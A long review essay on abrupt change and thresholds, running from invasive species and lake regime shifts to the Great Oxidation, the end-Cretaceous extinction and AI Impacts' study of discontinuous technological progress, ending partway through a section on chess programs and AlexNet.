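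Two invaders, spiny water fleas and zebra mussels, surged in Minnesota's Lake Mille Lacs in 2010 and 2011. *Simultaneous invasion decouples zebra mussels and water clarity* (Rantala, Branstrator and colleagues, 2022) reports that the density of native crustacean plankton fell by 93%, but summer clarity ended up at its pre-invasion level. The mussels were filtering 15–32% of the lake's water every day, which made up for the lost grazers. Food production had moved from the open water to the lake bed, and young walleye now grow more slowly, changes that monitoring summer clarity alone would not have detected.

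### A century unnoticed

When the spiny water flea broke out in Lake Mendota in 2009, researchers first thought it had arrived recently. Sediment cores and museum specimens later showed that it had been there for at least a decade, undetected by routine plankton sampling. *Time-series metagenomics reveals changing protistan ecology of a temperate dimictic lake* also reports traces of it in stored samples of the lake's DNA from before anyone saw it. Vander Zanden and colleagues call this a sleeper population and attribute the outbreak to an unusually cool summer, which let the animals build up a huge bank of eggs.

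The standard account of the animal's arrival in North America is off by much more. In that account, ships brought it from Europe in their ballast water shortly before its discovery in Lake Ontario in 1982. Kontou and colleagues took mud cores from seven invaded lakes in Ontario and found its spines in layers going back at least to the late nineteenth century. They found none in four nearby lakes where nobody has ever seen the animal. In Leech Lake, its DNA turned up in mud laid down between about 1867 and 1905, at least a century before nets first caught it there in 2005.

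The spines could have worked their way down into older mud, so the team radiocarbon-dated the spines themselves. The oldest batch dates from the early 1950s or earlier, which by itself proves only that the species was present about three decades before 1982. The evidence for a full century depends on the dating of the mud, which shows no sign of mixing, and on the DNA, whose amount rises and falls almost exactly with the number of spines.

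A predator that can multiply so quickly can stay hidden for so long partly because nets detect it poorly. A typical lake may hold several million spiny water fleas before one turns up in a net. Regular monitoring in the region also began only in the 1980s, and it covers fewer than 1% of Ontario's inland lakes. But poor detection can't be the whole explanation, because ten animals multiplying by 1.3 a year would number about 2.5 trillion after a century. Growing from ten to a million in that time takes an average factor of only about 1.12 a year, so something must have held the population close to its growth threshold for most of the century.

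Kontou and colleagues consider several explanations for what changed. The summer of 1982 was the region's third-coldest on record, and the summer of 1992, after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, was the coldest. Ordinary summers followed both. A cold summer followed by an ordinary one also seems to have set off the Mendota outbreak, though two cold summers are a small sample. Growing seasons have also become longer. Ships may have brought more of the animals, with new genes, although inspectors have never found the species in ballast water arriving from overseas. Kontou and colleagues also leave open whether the species is foreign, since it could have colonised the lakes naturally after the last ice age.

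If the spiny water flea was already present but scarce, the break would have been a change in conditions that let it multiply, rather than its arrival. Inspecting ships to keep it out would have come at least a century too late.

### Snakes on Guam and foxes in the Aleutians

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around 1950, probably in military cargo. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (1987), Julie Savidge argued that the snake had caused the decline of the island's forest birds. The birds had disappeared from one district after another as the snake spread. When she set traps baited with live birds, snakes took far more of the bait where wild birds had declined than where they survived.

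Wiles and colleagues measured Guam's bird losses in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), using surveys from 1976 to 1998. The snake had severely affected 22 of the island's 25 resident bird species, and 12 had probably stopped breeding on the main island. Declines of at least 90% took 8.9 years on average along roadside survey routes, but only 1.6 years at one 100-hectare forest site. The snake took about three decades to spread across Guam, so bird populations fell far more abruptly in any one patch of forest than across the whole island.

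Guam's forest depended on birds to carry its seeds. In *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* (2017), Rogers and colleagues compared Guam with nearby islands that still have their birds, and estimated that the loss of Guam's birds had cut the number of new seedlings of two common trees by 61–92%. Because those trees can live for decades, much of the change has yet to show in the canopy.

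Foxes changed the plants of Alaska's Aleutian Islands in a less obvious way. Fur traders released them on more than 400 Alaskan islands, according to *Predator-prey dynamics transform the tundra*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of a study by Croll and colleagues (2005). A few islands stayed free of foxes because releases failed or were never tried, so the researchers could do something close to an experiment by comparing nine islands with foxes to nine without.

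Seabirds feed at sea and leave their droppings on land, which fertilises the soil. The foxes ate the seabirds, and seabird density was nearly a hundred times lower on islands with foxes. Those islands received about 6 grams of droppings per square metre each year, while the others received 362 grams. Islands without foxes had lush grassland, and those with foxes had low shrubs and other tundra plants. The traders could have picked islands that were already different, so Croll and colleagues tested the effect of fertiliser on the plants directly. They fertilised plots on an island with foxes for three years, and grass took over.

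Seabirds may not affect vegetation everywhere. *Ornithogenic vegetation*, a study of the islands' longer history, describes a peat core from Carlisle Island with a clear chemical trace of seabird droppings but no noticeable shift in vegetation. Early human settlement and layers of volcanic ash make the core hard to interpret.

On both Guam and the Aleutians, the predator ate many kinds of prey, and the prey bred slowly or had no defences against it. *The impacts of biological invasions* associates these features with the worst outcomes. A predator with a varied diet is especially dangerous because it doesn't starve when one prey species runs out. On Guam, the snakes lived on lizards after the birds had gone.

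### Most newcomers change little

Guam is famous because cases like it are unusual. The best-known estimate of how unusual is the tens rule, which Williamson and Fitter set out in *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996). About one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, about one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, so about one import in a thousand becomes a pest. Williamson and Fitter counted anything from 5% to 20% as "ten percent", and they listed exceptions to the rule.

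The tens rule is badly wrong for vertebrates. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (2005), Jeschke and Strayer traced the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread. The overall rate was therefore about one in four, while the tens rule would predict one in a hundred. A species that spreads doesn't necessarily do harm.

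The largest count comes from the 2023 *Thematic Assessment Report on Invasive Alien Species and their Control* by IPBES, the United Nations-backed body that assesses research on biodiversity. It found more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide and evidence of harm from more than 3,500, or a little under one in ten. The share ranged from 6% of alien plants to 22% of alien invertebrates. The overall figure is close to the last step of the tens rule, but it averages very different groups. It also leaves out every introduction that failed, so the share of all introductions that do harm must be lower. However, the count of harmful species may be too low, because nobody has studied the effects of many established species.

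A species can also do harm without coming close to remaking an ecosystem. No comparable count exists for cases like Guam, so one in ten is a rough upper limit on how common they are. But the few bad cases do severe damage. Invasive species contributed to 60% of the recorded extinctions that IPBES assessed and were the only cause of 16%.

Even harmful species do little in most of the places they reach. Wisconsin's official list showed at least one of six invasive species in about 8% of the state's lakes. When researchers surveyed 458 lakes chosen partly at random, the estimate rose to 39%. Yet Vander Zanden and colleagues report that invaders, like native species, are usually scarce where they occur. A species that is scarce when surveyed can still do harm later. Researchers surveying Lake Mendota in 2005 would have classed the spiny water flea as harmless, if they had found any.

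### A reactor taken past the threshold

In 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago deliberately took a machine past a growth threshold. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that replace each one in the next generation. Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite into a large pile and kept k below 1 with rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

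The team could tell in advance that the pile was nearing the threshold. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies this trickle to a steady level, just as yearly arrivals kept the doomed animals at a steady 40. The level is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so it is 10 times the trickle at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. As the pile grew, Fermi plotted the inverse of the neutron count and extended the line to zero to predict when k would reach 1. An ecologist would need to know the number of arrivals to do the same for an invading species, and that number is usually unknown.

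On 2 December Fermi had the last rod drawn out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, but after the last one it kept rising. The reproduction factor was 1.0006. Richard Rhodes writes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that the neutrons were doubling every two minutes.

The count grew that slowly because, luckily, about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge late, by some 12 seconds on average. Without this delay, it would have doubled in little more than a second, since doubling at a k of 1.0006 takes about 1,155 generations and a neutron in such a pile lasts only about a thousandth of a second. The late neutrons stretch the average generation to about 0.08 seconds and the doubling time to a minute and a half, roughly what the team saw. Above a k of about 1.0065, the reaction would have sustained itself without the late neutrons and grown too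 fast for anyone to stop by hand. Fermi let the pile run for a few minutes at about half a watt, then ordered the rods back in. This brought k below 1 again, and the reaction died away.

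## How often ecosystems shift abruptly and stay shifted

Fermi could take his pile across its threshold and back, but ecologists usually have only the record of an ecosystem that changed once, and a fold is just one of the mechanisms that could have caused the change. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) gives five criteria for inferring a critical transition, ecologists' term for a regime shift through a fold. The shift must be abrupt, amplifying feedbacks must drive it, and the outside condition behind it must have changed gradually. The measurements must cluster around two or more distinct levels, and the shift must show hysteresis.

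Other mechanisms meet some of these criteria but not all.

| Cause of the shift | Abrupt | Amplifying feedback | Gradual driver | Distinct states | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Steep response without a fold | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Random disturbance | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sudden step in the outside condition | yes | no | no | yes | no |

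Hysteresis is the only one of the five criteria that distinguishes a fold from a merely steep response, and researchers can observe it only after conditions have at least partly reversed. An ecosystem that meets the other four criteria may therefore have no fold.

### Applying the criteria to shallow lakes

Ecologists cite shallow lakes more often than any other ecosystem as an example of alternative stable states, and the evidence for feedback is good. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) explains how fish add to the effects of the shading and loose sediment described earlier. In murky water, fish stir up the mud as they search for food, and they eat most of the tiny animals that graze on algae, because the grazers have no plants to hide in. Critics of the theory accept these feedbacks but doubt that they can hold a lake in one state for long.

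The evidence that lakes respond abruptly to gradual drivers is mixed. Nutrients often build up over decades, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that they can also arrive in pulses, which could explain a sudden change in a lake without a fold. The response can also be slow. Davidson and Sayer reported at a 2023 conference that mud from three shallow lakes showed decades of progressive biological change before the underwater plants disappeared.

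Distinct states are harder to find than the theory suggests. If lakes with similar nutrient levels can be either clear or murky, a large survey should find many of each and few in between. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for this pattern in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They measured algae by the pigment chlorophyll-a and averaged summer readings over one to five years. Averaging should smooth out year-to-year variation, so two real states should become easier to distinguish over longer periods, as they did in simulated lakes. In the real lakes, no second cluster appeared, and a single line relating chlorophyll to nutrients fitted the data better as the period lengthened.

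In the 99 lakes with five-year records, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in chlorophyll in a single year and 83% in five-year averages. The single-year figure for all the lakes was 44%, but comparing that with the 83% overstates the effect of averaging because the two figures cover different sets of lakes. *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* (2024) reports a similar pattern in 159 lakes from several continents. Nutrients explained 87% of the variation in five-year averages, by the median estimate, and only 12% of the short-term departures from them.

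These surveys are weakest at intermediate nutrient levels, for example between 50 and 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, which is the only range where the theory predicts two states. Very clean lakes should be clear and heavily polluted ones murky on any theory, and including both makes a straight line fit well. When Davidson and colleagues kept only intermediate nutrient levels, they had 27 lakes left with five-year averages. The overall pattern mostly held, but a sample that small can't rule out two states in a minority of lakes.

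The usual example of hysteresis is Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which Scheffer and colleagues included in their 2001 review. The lake's underwater plants collapsed around 1970 as phosphorus rose. They returned in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they vanished.

A lake with only one stable state could produce similar readings if it responded slowly. Suppose the amount of algae moves towards the nutrient level but closes only a fifth of the gap each year. Nutrients rise by 10 a year from 0 to 100, then fall at the same pace. Algae stand at 23 when nutrients pass 50 on the way up and at 65 when they pass 50 on the way down. Researchers would have to hold nutrients constant to distinguish this delay from hysteresis. After ten more years at 50, algae in the slow lake would be within 3 of 50 from either direction, while a lake with two stable states would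 stay in whichever state it was in. For real lakes, Davidson and colleagues cite lags of 10 to 15 years in fish and plants, and phosphorus stored in the mud can keep feeding algae after the inflow has fallen.

Managers have often tried something close to a direct test of whether lakes have two stable states. They remove the fish that eat the grazers, or add larger fish to eat those fish, without changing the nutrients. If a lake has two stable states, one large change of this kind should be enough to clear the water and keep it clear. The water often cleared dramatically, and early supporters of the theory counted this as evidence for it, though they cautioned that only several years of clear water would settle the matter. Davidson and colleagues report that lakes typically became murky again within five to ten years unless someone also cut the nutrients. Some of these lakes may have been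 too rich in nutrients for clear water ever to be stable, so the failures don't rule out two stable states in lakes with fewer nutrients.

A change in Sparkling Lake, Wisconsin, lasted longer. Researchers trapped invasive rusty crayfish there for eight years, starting in 2001, and reduced the catch rate by more than 95%. Native crayfish and sunfish gradually recovered. Vander Zanden and colleagues report that the new state has lasted nearly 15 years since trapping stopped, but statistical models did not distinguish between two stable states and a simple threshold. Managers had also restricted fishing for species that eat crayfish, so these fish may have kept crayfish numbers down after trapping ended.

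O'Brien and colleagues applied the criteria to long records from nine lakes, most of them deep. They analysed algae and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 records, and looked in each record for abrupt shifts both over time and against an index of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. Four of the 18 records showed critical transitions, and no lake had one in both groups. In Lake Mendota, the animal plankton shifted abruptly over time but not against the index, as one would expect if an invading species caused the shift.

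Four in 18 is not a rate for lakes in general, because earlier work had already reported regime shifts in four of the nine lakes. O'Brien and colleagues also call their classification a "best guess", since hysteresis can't be detected in a lake until conditions have reversed. The same problem arises in Spain's Lake Sanabria, where *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* (2024) reports only the beginnings of a second cluster and notes that a proper test of hysteresis would need a longer record. Davidson and colleagues also cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, very few of which met strict criteria.

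### A search through 36 sets of experiments

Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) made the widest search for thresholds, in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They used meta-analyses, which pool many experiments or observations on one question. They obtained usable data for 24 of 979 candidates and divided those 24 into 36 cases. The cases contained 4,601 measurements of how pressures such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of species affected an ecosystem function, such as plant growth.

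They tested each of the 36 cases in three ways. First, they checked whether the response changed as the pressure increased, which it did in 23 cases. Second, they checked whether the responses became more scattered beyond some level of pressure, as they should when some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others haven't. The scatter changed significantly in eight cases, but in three of these it grew only at the most extreme pressure, and in two it shrank. The remaining three were consistent with a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes given fertiliser. Third, they checked whether the responses fell into two clusters, and found none that did in any of the 36 cases.

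The result means little unless the tests can detect existing thresholds. To check this, Hillebrand and colleagues simulated nine patterns of response, five of them with thresholds, and generated 1,000 datasets for each pattern at each level of noise. Without noise, the tests worked almost perfectly. With moderate noise, the test for clusters became useless. The paper is inconsistent about the test for scatter. According to the main text, it is reliable only on nearly ideal data unless all ecosystems share the same threshold, but according to the methods section, it is highly reliable until the noise is about half the size of the signal.

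Averaging data from different ecosystems can hide their thresholds, even without noise. Suppose ten lakes each jump from 0 to 1, one at a nutrient level of 1, another at 2, and so on up to 10. Their average rises in equal steps of 0.1. A test for clusters could still reveal the jumps, because each reading is 0 or 1. It would fail if the jumps also differed in size and the readings were noisy, which is likely when one dataset covers many kinds of ecosystem.

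On the western coast of the Baltic Sea, abrupt local changes added up to a gradual regional one. Eklöf, Sundblad and colleagues (2020), in *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance*, combined surveys of young fish in nearly 500 shallow bays from 1979 to 2017. In 48% of the yearly surveys, the predators, perch and pike, made up at least 90% of the fish counted. In another 42%, their prey, the three-spined stickleback, did. Over time, stickleback dominance spread towards the mainland. The distance from the open sea at which predators and stickleback were equally likely to dominate grew from about 8 kilometres in 1996 to 21 in 2014. In the one bay with a 34-year record, the switch to stickleback dominance came abruptly in 2004.

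Sticklebacks eat the larvae of perch and pike, so once they dominate a bay, they tend to keep dominating it. The Baltic case therefore meets the criteria of feedback and distinct states and, in at least one bay, abruptness. It doesn't establish hysteresis, because the causes of the predators' decline have not been reversed. Those causes probably include fishing, seals and damaged spawning grounds. A manager who looked only at the coast-wide average would see a gradual decline.

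Lade and colleagues (2021) replied to Hillebrand and colleagues that failing to find thresholds in pooled data doesn't undermine the evidence from individual ecosystems. They added that knowing a threshold exists can make people more cautious even if nobody knows where it is, as experiments with people sharing a resource have shown. Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agreed that thresholds exist and restated their claim as being about detecting them. But they pointed out that studies that find no threshold are hard to publish, so a list of positive cases doesn't show how common thresholds are. They also noted that the people in those experiments had been told about the threshold. But real fisheries regularly set quotas above the limit scientists recommend, or at the top of the range if scientists give one.

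Hillebrand and colleagues are more convincing about management. If nobody can locate a threshold in data from thousands of experiments, there is little evidence for a policy that treats all pressure below some level as safe, and they found large responses even to small pressures. Lade and colleagues are right that this doesn't show thresholds are rare. Three positive results in 36 tests can't be used to estimate how often ecosystems have thresholds, because noise could have hidden many of them, and chance alone would produce about two positive results at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the experiments were also short, seldom lasting more than tens of generations of the organisms involved.

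Hillebrand later joined researchers from Stockholm, where most of his critics work, to examine why such disputes go unresolved. Their paper, *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022), argues that this is partly because each side uses different kinds of evidence, and because demonstrating a theory brings more prestige than investigating how widely it applies.

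### Testing the warning signals

The best evidence that ecosystems can show warning signs before they shift comes from lakes that researchers changed deliberately. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Peter Lake, near the border between Wisconsin and Michigan. The researchers gradually added largemouth bass to overturn a food web dominated by smaller fish, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Statistical warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the food web finished changing.

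In *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) then used the signals to decide when to stop fertilising Peter Lake. They stopped once its indicators passed preset limits. Algae soon declined, while another lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. A lake with no fold would also have recovered when the fertiliser stopped, so the experiment shows that the signals can be useful, but not that there was a critical transition to avert. The researchers also knew which change they were causing and could choose their measurements to suit it.

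Ordinary monitoring data are a harder test for the indicators. O'Brien and colleagues took 286 plankton records from their nine lakes, 44 of which led up to a critical transition, and cut off each record before any transition. They tried the classical indicators on single records and on several records combined. They also tried EWSNet, a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of a transition. The most successful approach combined several records and recalculated the indicators with each new reading. It was right 71% of the time with yearly data and 59% with monthly data, but the uncertainty around both figures includes 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

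An overall score can fail to show that an indicator gives an alarm for almost every record or almost none. The table therefore gives both the hit rate (the share of real transitions that triggered an alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of records without a transition that did).

| Indicator | Hits, monthly | False alarms, monthly | Hits, yearly | False alarms, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
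| EWSNet, unscaled version | 92% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled version | 12% | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| Best all-round indicator | 62% | 51% | 70% | 48% |

About 15% of the records were heading for a transition. At that rate, an alarm from the best all-round indicator on yearly data raises the chance of a transition to 21%. An alarm from the unscaled version of EWSNet leaves it at about 15%.

These results are poor even though O'Brien and colleagues processed the data in whatever way gave the most hits. But some of their 44 transitions may not have been critical ones, which would make good indicators look bad. They also applied the indicators to every group of plankton, including those unlikely to show slowing, and did not retrain EWSNet for each lake, although its developers recommend doing so.

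Better data would not remove every difficulty. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, review work showing that the usual signals can also precede changes that are not catastrophic shifts. In some models, changing conditions narrow the valley rather than flatten it, so the system recovers faster as the transition approaches, and variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating the indicators as evidence of changing resilience, not as predictions of collapse.

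### The rise of oxygen

About 2.4 billion years ago, atmospheric oxygen rose from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level to more than a hundredth. Microbes had probably been producing oxygen for at least 300 million years by then. To explain why it took so long to accumulate, Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson (2006) proposed in *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation* that the atmosphere had two stable states.

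Ultraviolet light drives reactions in which gases such as methane use up oxygen. Once oxygen passes about a hundred-thousandth of its present level, it forms enough ozone to block much of that light in the lower atmosphere. Oxygen then lasts longer, more of it accumulates, and the ozone shield strengthens. In the model of Goldblatt and colleagues, the low-oxygen state lies below a hundred-thousandth of the present level and the high-oxygen state above about one two-hundredth, so the two differ by a factor of at least 500. A small, slow change in the supply of oxygen or of the gases that consume it could move the atmosphere from one state to the other.

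The main evidence for the timing comes from sulphur isotopes. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light produces an unusual mixture of these isotopes, which ends up in sediment. The mixture disappears when oxygen passes roughly a hundred-thousandth of its present level. Poulton and colleagues (2021), in *A 200-million-year delay in permanent atmospheric oxygenation*, found that the mixture disappeared and returned in South African rocks. They concluded that oxygen first passed that level about 2.43 billion years ago but did not stay above it permanently until about 2.22 billion years ago.

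Repeated swings in oxygen are evidence against a single, irreversible switch, but they don't refute the two-state model. A system with a tipping point in each direction will switch back if conditions reverse far enough, and this period included several global ice ages. The sulphur signal also can't show how large a swing was. An atmosphere that varied between half and twice the critical oxygen level would leave much the same trace as one that moved between the two states. Some late signals may also come from older rocks. Reinhard, Planavsky and Lyons argued in 2013 that rivers could have carried old sulphur from eroding rocks into younger sediment after the air already contained oxygen.

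The oxygen rise therefore has a plausible feedback and a plausible gradual driver, but distinct states and hysteresis have so far been shown only in models. Its abruptness is also uncertain. Wogan and colleagues (2022) simulated the chemistry over time and found that a switch could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 years. They also found that intermediate oxygen levels were easily disturbed, which would help to explain the swings. Rocks this old can rarely be dated precisely enough to show how long the switch took. If samples lie 10 million years apart, a change that took 5 million years has an even chance of falling entirely between two of them, and will then look instantaneous.

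### The end-Cretaceous extinction

The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago caused an abrupt shift without a gradual driver or a fold bifurcation, and about three-quarters of all species died out. Alvarez and colleagues (1980) inferred the impact from a thin layer of clay found in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand. The clay held 20 to 160 times the normal amount of iridium, a metal that is common in asteroids and rare in the Earth's crust.

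Whether the impact was a pure shock depends on the state of the ecosystems it hit. Huge volcanic eruptions in India had begun before the impact. *Time Scales of Critical Events Around the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (Renne and colleagues, 2013) suggested that the impact struck ecosystems already close to a threshold, much as disease struck the overfished Caribbean reefs. *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Hull and colleagues, 2020) used ancient temperatures and a model of the carbon cycle to argue instead that the main release of volcanic gas before the impact had ended distinctly before it struck, and that only the impact coincided with the extinction. This evidence favours a pure shock, at least in the oceans.

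Gaps in the rock can make a slow extinction look like a sudden one. Suppose species die out at a steady rate over 500,000 years, and erosion later removes the layers from the middle 400,000. Four-fifths of the species will then seem to vanish at a single level in the rock. Signor and Lipps explained in 1982 that a sudden extinction can also look gradual, because the last fossil of a rare species is usually much older than its last living member.

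Geologists guard against both errors by comparing many sites and dating the layers directly. Renne and colleagues showed that the impact and the extinction happened within 32,000 years of each other. That is remarkably precise for events so old, but it would not by itself distinguish a one-year catastrophe from a decline over 20,000 years. The evidence for a much faster extinction comes from the physics of the impact, which would have darkened the sky within days.

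Renne and colleagues estimate that the disturbance to atmospheric carbon probably lasted less than 5,000 years. Forests and plankton eventually flourished again, but the extinct species never returned.

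## Technologies that leapt ahead of their trend

Written records often give the day an engineer surpassed the previous best and by how much, whereas geologists can seldom tell from rocks how long an extinction took. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) uses such written records to measure jumps in technology.

The unit is again years of past progress, minus the years that have passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so this is a jump of 95 years. By the same rule, the imaginary machine in the first section made a jump of 19 years rather than 20, because one year of progress was due anyway.

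AI Impacts (2019) points out that, because of this subtraction, the method finds no jump if a record stands for a century and someone then makes up the century's expected progress at once.

The group counts a jump if it puts a technology at least ten years ahead of its trend, and calls it large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. A researcher then judges whether the old trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. Jumps that pass this test are called "robust", but many fail it. For example, the data on book production in western Europe are noisy and have one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best-guess curve is not very surprising.

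### Ten clear jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to over ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to over a century. There were 88 jumps from 63 events, since one event can move several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Quantity | Jump in years |
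|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BCE | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached by an object | 227 |
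| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

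The researchers chose these trends because they looked discontinuous, so the trends are not a fair sample of technology. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good ones, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), which is at best a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar trends.

The list also depends on judgement. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected that more careful work might change one or two of the ten entries, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, is a good candidate for removal. The group had no long series for the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. On an exponential trend, the ship was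 about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens so fast that it reaches infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been earlier, because the curve passes every possible size by the late 1860s. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and nobody built one larger than the *Great Eastern* for some forty years.

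### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit weight of the explosive. According to Grace, relative effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

The size of this jump in years depends heavily on the assumed trend. Explosives gained 1.5 in a thousand years, or 0.0015 a year, and at that constant rate they would have taken three million years to reach 4,500. If they improved exponentially instead, two doublings in a thousand years means one every 500 years, so the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. The estimate of 7,000 years is of the same order of magnitude as the exponential result.

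Measuring jumps in years also makes them look smaller in fast-moving fields. If explosives had been doubling in effectiveness every year, the same weapon would have been only about 11 years early and would barely have counted as a jump. So even if a fast-moving technology has never jumped a century ahead of its trend, its biggest single step may still have been large.

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that could explain the jump. They used a newly discovered phenomenon, fission, and the energy stored in nuclei is far greater than the energy in chemical bonds. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists recognised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, so nobody had spent decades making weak ones. Finally, a bomb needs a critical mass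 of material to sustain its chain reaction, the growth threshold that Fermi's pile had crossed in 1942. The scarcity of bomb material probably mattered too. Inventors usually start with a crude device and improve it in small steps, but it made little sense to use such scarce material on a weak prototype.

Past explosives would have been no help in predicting any of this. Physics was more useful, because physicists could calculate how much energy fission releases from the masses of uranium and its fission products.

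Nuclear weapons do not clearly show a jump, or even an improvement, in explosive power per dollar, although the cost estimates are very uncertain. Someone who wanted to blast rock as cheaply as possible might have noticed no break in 1945. An air force cared far more about energy per unit of weight, because a single aircraft could now carry enough explosive power to destroy a city.

### Crossing the Atlantic

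Four of the ten events in the table are faster ways to get something across the Atlantic. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, or about ten minutes a word. A message of 140 characters, the length AI Impacts used, is about 25 words and would have taken about four hours. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the jump of 2,085 years applies only to short messages.

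The 1858 cable failed after about a month. The next working cable came eight years later, and the delay seems to have been mostly due to lack of support. The new cable was so much faster that the 1858 jump is almost invisible on a chart that includes both. Grace suspects that the persistence of Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts, brought the link forward by years, though this would have made little difference to the size of the jump. On a broader measure of telecommunications, a link's data rate multiplied by its length, there was no jump of even ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015.

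Aircraft show how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead to count as a jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster for another 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. When Alcock and Brown crossed in a modified bomber in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so all those years of improvement appeared in the record at once. Like the spiny water flea before its outbreaks, aircraft had already been present but undetected by this particular measurement.

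A ballistic missile's range depends on its speed, because it has no power for most of its flight and has to start fast enough to coast to its target. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees, the most efficient angle, travels a distance R at a horizontal speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this is about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots. In the group's data, the fastest crossing before the missile was by a Lockheed Constellation in 1945, at 288 knots. The first missile able to cross the Atlantic was bound to beat that record by a huge margin unless aircraft had reached similar speeds first. As Grace points out, people could have predicted the jump from the speed of rockets, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings.

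### Famous inventions without a clear jump

An invention can be important without showing up as a jump in a trend. Penicillin is remembered for transforming medicine, and syphilis was one of its main early uses, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015. Deaths fell most steeply slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked almost as well in patients who took it, though penicillin was much less unpleasant, so more patients probably took it. AI Impacts also looked for a jump in the total burden of treatment, including the suffering it caused, but had no proper data. Treatments had already been improving radically before penicillin, and not long before it they had included mercury and deliberate infection with malaria.

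Chess programs improved even more smoothly. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018, the most striking point, in 2008, was only four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest is often called a turning point, was also only a few years ahead, although the trend used for comparison covered just two years.

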